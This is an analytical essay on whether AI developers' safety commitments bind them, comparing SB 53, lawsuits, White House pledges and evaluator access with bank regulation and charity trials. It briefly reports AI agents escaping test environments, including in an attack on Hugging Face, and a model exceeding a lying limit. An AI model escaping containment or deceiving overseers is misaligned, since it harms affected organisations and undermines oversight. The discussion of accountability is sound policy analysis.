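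Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. This is a serious argument, because if every sentence of a safety policy can lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will remove the ambitious ones. With two documents, Anthropic can aim higher in the voluntary policy than it would in a legally binding one, and outsiders can read both.

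Anthropic's pledge to pause was the promise people had heard of, but SB 53 didn't oblige the company to keep it. Anthropic dropped the pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, without having to change its compliance framework. Gallagher sees this as a failure that current laws can't address. But even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification, which it published anyway.

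SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the compliance framework. The attorney general could therefore act if Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it.

Gallagher also points out that an audit wouldn't solve the problem, since an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. She prefers the model used in accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the standards for American companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees that body, so no company writes the rules for its own audit. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the flexibility of SB 53 is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. A standards body could address his objection,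 because engineers could update its rules without a new law. But it would need to be independent enough to keep the largest developers from writing the standards through it.

### Suing over safety claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, relying on laws older than SB 53. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment.

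The part of the case most relevant to safety commitments is Bonta's claim, in the complaint, that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could constrain OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

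OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said that since the attack it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested either side's claims. OpenAI's point about other labs may not help it much in court, because the deception claim depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

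The case also shows that even a state can struggle to get information from an unwilling company. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

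At the federal level, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material to the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. But it usually can't seek fines until it has obtained an order and the company has broken it.

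In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the government told the FTC to make sure its investigations didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". But the FTC still pursues companies for false claims about their AI products, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Those would seem to include false claims about safety testing.

### The White House Joint Commitment

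On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team makes sure these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

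The document contains no threshold, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no pause. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but did not name the FTC, as agencies that could tackle bad actors.

A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in America for security risks, argues that the Joint Commitment doesn't require the companies to do anything. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official compares it with the agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The commitment's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because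 nobody can prove that a company broke a promise worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to discuss standards.

Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* takes the opposite view, that the FTC can enforce such commitments. It argues that the companies told the public how they would control their models, and that if customers relied on a company's statement and the company didn't do what it said, the statement misled them.

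The document's wording supports this argument more than the CFIUS comparison suggests. Near the end, the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). A company that never hired an outside auditor would have trouble explaining that sentence, but one that hired a lenient auditor would be much safer, because the document doesn't define "robust" controls or an adequate audit. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Few people asking a chatbot for recipes would care about a board committee, though a bank choosing an AI supplier might.

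Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC wants to act. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, thinks the agency should use its existing powers before it gets new ones. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly about agents that operated outside their test environments. Some of those incidents predate the White House document, so the investigation is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a breach of that document.

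The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the idea of a flexible public promise that the FTC could enforce, but worries about how little the document limits the government. The document doesn't specify which agency decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or whether the penalty could be an export ban. Officials could use that freedom to punish a company they dislike. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, objects to relying on the companies at all. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and asks Congress to act.

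Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments. This comes closer to a promise to pause, because the companies agreed to shut down systems when things go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

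### What outside evaluators can check

Before anyone can enforce a company's promise, they have to find out whether the company broke it. An external evaluator can help, but what it can verify depends on the access the company gives it.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product the public uses | Whether safeguards hold up against ordinary users and skilled attackers | What the model can do without safeguards, and any model the company keeps for itself |
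| The model without safeguards, before release | Dangerous abilities, given enough time and good tools | Whether the company later changes the model, and how staff use it |
| Internal documents, logs and interviews | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Anything that staff did not record or did not hand over |
| Employee-like access inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the reports, and whether a pause happened | Projects the company closes to the evaluator, and problems nobody has noticed |

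METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows the limits of document access. METR found the miscounted survey answer but not the disabled bioweapon filters, which had left no logs.

Even an evaluator with the deepest access needs the company's permission to work. The company can choose who comes in, when the work starts, which systems are off limits and what the evaluator may publish. If it dislikes the findings, it can invite someone else next time. An evaluator that depends on these invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it isn't paid. SB 53 doesn't change this. It requires a company to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a company could truthfully report that none did.

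Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, reduce some of these problems. They can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report, and a company has more difficulty controlling what they see over six months than during a two-week visit. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI followed, though neither seems to give them all the access it promised.

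Evaluators who spend a long time at a company may come to share its researchers' views. They also have no power to stop anything. Congressman Ted Lieu welcomed the plan but told Amodei that it would have limited effect if Anthropic couldn't control its models, and asked him to certify that the company could switch them off (quoted in The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

A company would have less influence over its evaluators if it couldn't choose them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which each large developer would hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that evaluators would receive ratings and a system would assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. A law could also give evaluators a right of access and make it an offence to refuse them entry.

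### Giving a regulator the power to say no

In its June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding heavy-handed powers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

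Amodei went further in his November essay. As summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed that companies assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government have authority to block models it considers unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, so the law could stop development as well as release. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

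A regulator with these powers could prevent a company from escaping a pause by rewriting its own threshold. If the threshold is in a law or regulation, the company can lobby to change it but can't change it alone. Rivals face the same rule, so a company that pauses no longer loses the market to them, at least within one country. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and existing liability for harm to remain in place even for companies that comply.

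Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, argues that slowing down is not enough. Representative Ro Khanna had already answered Amodei's September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and testing but doubts that they would constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

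Others fear the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large developers with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Ferguson makes a similar point about listening only to incumbents. The concern about officials is fair, and applies to any agency that can close a business. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger, though a court would struggle to review a technical judgement in a few days.

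A regulator may also run out of time. OpenAI's blueprint for regulation would require CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards, to test a model before its release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI could not block a release under that plan, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then in effect approve models by being slow. If developers instead had to wait for a decision, as drug companies do, the same shortage of staff would stop safe models too. But having to wait would give developers a strong reason to want a well-funded regulator, which OpenAI's plan does not.

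None of this is close to becoming federal law. Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 other senators. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, might get that many votes.

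## Evidence on whether binding commitments change how institutions behave

Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. Each company had promised to do roughly that, but it is unclear whether the promises caused these actions because nobody could observe what the companies would have done without them.

A commitment works if the institution behaves differently because of it, for instance by holding back a product it would have sold or by building safeguards a year earlier. It can also work by helping outsiders tell when the institution has failed and penalize it, even if the institution behaves exactly as before. xAI's limit on lying at most helped outsiders tell, because it showed that Grok Code Fast 1 was over the limit but nobody penalized xAI.

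Because AI companies choose whether to promise a pause, it is hard to tell whether a promise changes what they do. Suppose ten companies each build a dangerous model. Five have cautious managers who would pause with or without a promise, and five have managers who would never pause. The cautious managers give up little by promising, so they promise and the others don't. When the test results arrive, the five companies that promised pause and the other five don't, so the promises seem to have worked even though every company did what it would have done without them.

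Counting pauses can also understate a promise's effect, because a company that takes its promise seriously may get its safeguards ready in time and never need to pause. This may have happened at Anthropic in 2025.

Only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, too few for researchers to reliably compare companies that made promises with similar ones that didn't and follow both groups over time. The twelve also wrote their own promises, revised them often and kept much of their conduct secret. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026 after break-ins, and might have done so without any promise. SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks measure what the companies wrote, so they can't show whether the promises changed behavior. Studies of registration in medicine and psychology cover far more cases, but even there researchers struggle to separate the effect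 of registering from the effects of other differences.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and help people recognise AI-made pictures and sound, but they did not promise to pause anything.

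Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them, using documents the companies themselves had published before the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

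A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish such evidence, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. So we can't infer from the 17% how easy the weights would be to steal. But as Wang and colleagues point out, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more.

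High scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other actions worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

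The scores don't show that the promises changed what companies did. One of the searches covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the score partly measures how easy it was for each company to make the promises.

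To separate the effect of a promise from existing practice, researchers would want scores from before 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest the more modest step of having each company report, six months after signing, what it did and whether it changed course. These reports would be useful, though companies would be tempted to credit the promise for work they had already planned.

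The study is more informative about accountability. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and its three-page text was so vague that two researchers scoring independently disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments. Two years after the first commitments, four people needed hundreds of documents to work out roughly whether companies had kept their promises, so an ordinary customer or journalist had little chance of finding out.

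### Banks that regulators must close

Bank regulation comes closer to what a strict safety framework would need, because the triggers are numerical and the law requires a response. The triggers are based on *capital*, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $95 million has capital of $5 million, or 5% of its assets. If it loses more than that, it can't repay everyone, and the government's deposit insurance fund has to cover insured depositors.

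Regulators of a weak bank face their own commitment problem, because closing the bank hurts people immediately, whereas waiting might save it. In the 1980s they often waited. *Bank Supervision* (1991), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks' managers. In about half the cases, their efforts improved neither the bank's capital nor its underlying problems. GAO judged that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. It called for "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices.

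That December Congress passed a law that included a system of tripwires, known as *prompt corrective action*, but its mandatory steps depended mainly on capital. Simplified to a single ratio, the rules that took effect a year later worked like this:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
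| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to rebuild its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for instance by making the bank raise money, merge or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must normally close or take over the bank within 90 days |

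Banks report their ratios publicly every quarter. The law binds the regulator as well as the bank, so a supervisor who wants to give a friendly manager another year has to explain why the law allows it.

Aggarwal and Jacques (1998) studied the effects of the corrective action rules on banks' capital and risk-taking together, because a bank that raises more capital may then make riskier loans. They concluded that the rules had led banks to increase capital and operate more safely, according to American Banker's *Corrective Action Rules Working, Study Finds*. Equity capital rose 28% in the two years after Congress passed the law, and bank failures fell steeply.

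The increase in bank capital is hard to credit entirely to the law, because new international capital standards came in at about the same time and the economy was recovering. A bank that had more capital in 1993 may have raised it because of the law's tripwires, because of the international standards, or because it was making money again. No banks failed between June 2004 and January 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) attributes the calm that followed the law to sustained economic growth and describes the rules as largely untested before 2007.

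More than 300 banks then failed in about four years, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. In *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015) compared this crisis with the one of 1986–92. Banks had lent much more against commercial property before the later crisis. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, their higher capital offset that risk, and the number of failures mainly reflected the severity of the economic shock. But the insurance fund lost much more than in the earlier crisis, even though the 1991 law was meant in large part to limit its losses. One possible reason is that the accounting figures used for the law's triggers changed too late.

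For example, suppose the bank with $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital has made $8 million in loans that borrowers will never repay, but has so far admitted to losing only $2 million. It reports $3 million in capital, about 3.1% of its assets, and the law requires it to write a recovery plan. In reality, its debts exceed its assets by $3 million, and somebody will lose that money however quickly the regulator acts. The managers are not necessarily lying, because they may sincerely expect some of the borrowers to recover.

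GAO found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through the process, so for the banks that failed, the rules didn't do what Congress wanted. This comparison leaves out banks that went through the process and survived, which the rules may have saved. Regulators also told GAO that the rules made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to build up capital.

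GAO also found that other warning signs, such as the quality of a bank's loans and whether it could raise cash quickly, helped to predict failure. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on regulators' watch lists, on average for more than a year. Regulators could have used their discretion to intervene in that time, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or hit a capital trigger.

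GAO had described regulators in much the same way in 1991, when they had discretion over everything. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately where it required action, though a framework based on capital had inherent limits. The same regulators hesitated when they had a choice, which suggests that binding rules do change conduct. This is not proof, because by the time a bank's reported capital has fallen to 2%, its condition is so obvious that a regulator might have closed it anyway.

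GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action, and the bank regulators generally agreed. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 thought the framework needed modifying. Safety margins in AI thresholds are likewise meant to keep developers from acting too late, but they also need a measure that responds quickly to changing conditions. Raising the closure threshold from 2% to 3% would not have helped much with the bank that was already $3 million short.

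### Stress tests and the fight over the models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a different, forward-looking test. Every year it estimates how much banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It publishes the results for each bank and uses them to set how much capital that bank must hold.

Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and the Fed projects that this would fall to 8.5% at the worst point of the recession. The Fed adds this 3.5-point fall to the dividends the bank plans to pay over a year, say 0.5 points, to get a *stress capital buffer* of 4%. The bank needs this buffer on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, for a total of 8.5%, and the very largest banks need more. A bank that drops below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and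 bonuses, which tighten the further it drops.

A bank neither scores its own stress test nor decides what the result means. It can still change the result by changing what it owns, which is why the Fed long kept parts of its models secret. A bank that knew the model underestimated losses on one kind of loan could buy more of those loans and look safer without being safer. If many banks did this, they would all be exposed to the same error in the model. A company that trains an AI model on leaked test questions also improves its result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure, but its competitors' models don't fail along with it.

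Banks objected that they couldn't check or contest a calculation that determined how much they could pay out. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Fed, complaining that opaque models had produced volatile results (Hintze 2026). In a statement carried in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they argued that the secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules, raised the cost of credit and slowed job creation. Banks have an interest in lower capital requirements, but they could still be right that the model misjudged their loans.

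The Fed largely conceded in October 2025, when it published its stress test models for comment. It also proposed to publish the models every year and to invite comments on material changes before using them (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to American Banker, Fed governor Stephen Miran called the test "obscure since inception" and said it had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring.

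The new system wasn't ready for the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve (2026) said it would use the previous year's models, with a few exceptions, while it considered the comments. On 4 February it finalized the test's hypothetical recession, which was much the same as the draft banks had been able to read since October. According to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), the Fed also voted to leave existing buffers in place until 2027, so the 2026 results would not raise or lower any bank's buffer that year.

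The lawsuit is some evidence that the buffers matter, since banks would be unlikely to sue over a test that had no effect on them. Whether the test made them safer is harder to say, because other capital rules could also have done so. The dispute also shows that when companies don't control their own tests, the people affected may challenge the method, sometimes with good reason. An AI regulator that based a pause on secret questions should expect a similar lawsuit.

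### What ended No Lean Season

The charity Evidence Action voluntarily tested its programme in Bangladesh at full scale and published the results. The programme, No Lean Season, lent poor farm workers about $20 for a bus ticket to places where they could find work in the hungry months before the harvest. In small trials in 2008 and 2014, the offer of money raised the share of households that sent someone away to work by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. Families who sent a migrant because of the offer ate roughly 500 more calories per person per day.

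The charity and its partners had promised in advance to test the programme progressively before deciding whether to expand it, but the charity was vaguer about what would make it stop. In NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019), Karen Levy of Evidence Action describes a general vow to shut down programmes that aren't having an impact. NPR reported this vow only after the poor result, and gave no figure for how small an impact would count as none. The Global Innovation Fund, one of the programme's funders, had been a little more specific. *A review of five GIF investments focused on Randomised Control Trials* (2024) says the fund's grant was to prepare the programme for at least 90,000 travel subsidies "if the results of the RCT [randomised trial] are positive", but does not define "positive".

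For the 2017 season, the charity offered loans to about 158,000 households, up from 16,000 the year before. Researchers from Yale, the London School of Economics and the University of California, Davis, helped run a trial alongside the loans to try to replicate the earlier gains in migration, food and income (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018, *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*). One of the researchers, Mushfiq Mobarak, had come up with the idea for the programme, so he had reasons to hope it would succeed.

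GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that the preliminary analysis found no evidence of any effect on migration and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had named No Lean Season a top charity less than a year earlier. It had expected the programme to produce about 80% of the extra migration seen in the best of the earlier trials. After the new results, it lowered that figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of the programme's benefit per dollar, and removed the programme from its list of top charities.

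The researchers' preferred explanation is that staff had loan targets that were too low for the number of eligible people. The local organisation that made the loans had expected to find about 100,000 eligible people and found about 160,000, but it didn't raise the number of loans it asked each staff member to make. Staff could reach their targets by lending to the people at the front of the queue, who were going to travel anyway. Those loans counted as much as loans to people who could not otherwise have gone, even though they did no good. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, found that lending nearly stopped in 2017 once the organisation reached its overall target.

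Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season in November 2018 but kept running the programme, which still had more than two years' funding. It changed the instructions to staff and ran another round that season, with another trial. Global Innovation Fund counts more than 130,000 loans in all, while Evidence Action counts just over 40,000 in the 2017 round. If both figures are right, the programme made more loans in the next round than in 2017, when the results were disappointing. Continuing was defensible, since the charity thought it knew what had gone wrong and was testing a fix, but in practice Levy's vow to "shut it down" allowed a second attempt.

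Evidence Action also had other reasons to end the programme. In February 2019 it heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe a government agency to approve the programme. An outside investigation could not confirm this, partly because the partner gave only limited cooperation, but Evidence Action ended the relationship. It explains in *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that finding a new partner and rebuilding might take one to two years, and that after the 2017 result it had better uses for the effort. A month before the allegations, a truck had fallen on a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people, including five from households in the programme, four of whom were under 18. Evidence Action says the accident did not drive its decision.

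The charity closed the programme in June 2019, before it had the results of the second trial. Those results were mixed. Mitchell and colleagues report that in 2018 the loan offer raised migration by about 12 percentage points in the original districts, far less than in the early trials, and had no effect in the new ones. Their paper is preliminary, but it suggests that a strict rule to stop after one failed trial would have closed a programme that still did some good in places.

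So the poor result ended the fundraising and, together with the loss of the partner, ended the programme. Perhaps Evidence Action would have closed it anyway. The charity's real binding commitment was the trial. Once outside researchers were collecting the data and funders were waiting for it, Evidence Action could not easily hide the result, and GiveWell would have moved its recommendation elsewhere whatever the charity had promised. Being open also did the charity less harm than one might expect. A GiveWell researcher told NPR that the decision "makes us trust them more".

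### Others that stopped, with and without a promise

The Global Innovation Fund has a similar standing rule. A project starts with up to $230,000, and one that relies on public or charitable money can't get more than $2.3 million without rigorous evidence that it works and is worth the cost. This is easier to enforce than a promise to stop, because further funding stops by default if the evidence is missing.

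The fund's review covers four other early grants. One paid for a trial in Pakistan of small payments to parents who had their children vaccinated. The trial succeeded and attracted $27.7 million from another donor. Another grant supported a scheme that let Filipino workers in the Gulf label the money they sent home for particular uses. The scheme did not increase the amount they sent, and the fund concluded that the evidence did not support expanding it. The fund also cancelled a project to fortify rice in India after problems with manufacturing, regulation and the pandemic.

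The remaining grant went to a programme in Botswana that warned girls about the risk of HIV from older boyfriends. The fund had expected to support a second year whatever the trial found, as long as it approved revised goals, but it cancelled the grant after the first results were ambiguous. Evidence Action, a partner in the programme, also decided not to expand it. A later analysis of the trial found that the programme had reduced teenage pregnancy, so the fund may have stopped too soon. The fund had not promised to stop, which shows that a cancelled programme is not always evidence that a commitment worked.

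After an inconclusive evaluation, Evidence Action also dropped a programme that advised mothers in Kenya. It says it sets high thresholds and sticks to them, but does not say what they are.

Drug companies provide a stricter example. Many large trials have an independent board that reviews the results as they come in and has written rules, set beforehand, for when to recommend stopping. In December 2006 such a board told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million, but it ended the trial and the drug's development within a day or so. It would have faced regulators and many lawsuits if it had continued, so the board's rules were only part of the pressure to stop.

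These examples are few, and the charitable ones come from a small circle in which the same funders and researchers keep appearing. None of the charities or funders named the figure at which it would stop. The examples can't show how often organisations make such promises, or how often they break them by quietly carrying on after a bad result.

### Who measures, who decides and who can change the rule

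| Case | Who measures | Who decides what happens | Can the party it binds change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety frameworks | Mostly the company | The company | Yes, usually by publishing a new version |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Nobody officially; Wang and colleagues tried | The company | It hardly needs to, because the wording is so loose |
| Prompt corrective action | The bank, under accounting rules and with examiners checking | The regulator, within limits set by law | Banks can't, and regulators need Congress to remove their main duties |
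| Stress tests | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve, with automatic limits on payouts | Banks can't, but they can sue and lobby |
| No Lean Season | University researchers | The charity, while funders decided about their own money | Yes |

An outside judge and a fixed rule clearly help, but the commitments in the table don't divide neatly into those that held and those that failed. Evidence Action mostly kept its vow, even though it could have rewritten it at any time. Regulators kept to the 1991 law, but the insurance fund still lost billions because banks measured their own losses and the law's trigger depended on how soon they admitted them. Legal force doesn't guarantee compliance either, since more than a third of the trial results due on the American register were missing while regulators fined nobody.

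Unlike most of an AI company's customers, Evidence Action's donors were paying for what the trial measured, so a bad result gave them a direct reason to stop. Most people who pay for a chatbot want help with their work, and the model is no less useful for that if an evaluation finds it could also help a poisoner. Customers are therefore much less likely to hold an AI company to a promise to pause, and the pressure has to come more from employees, insurers, investors or the law.

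Banks also fail often enough that GAO could compare hundreds of failures, see that the capital trigger had come too late, and recommend a better one. That many failures from AI thresholds set too high would be unacceptable, so developers and regulators will have to find the mistakes through near misses and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.
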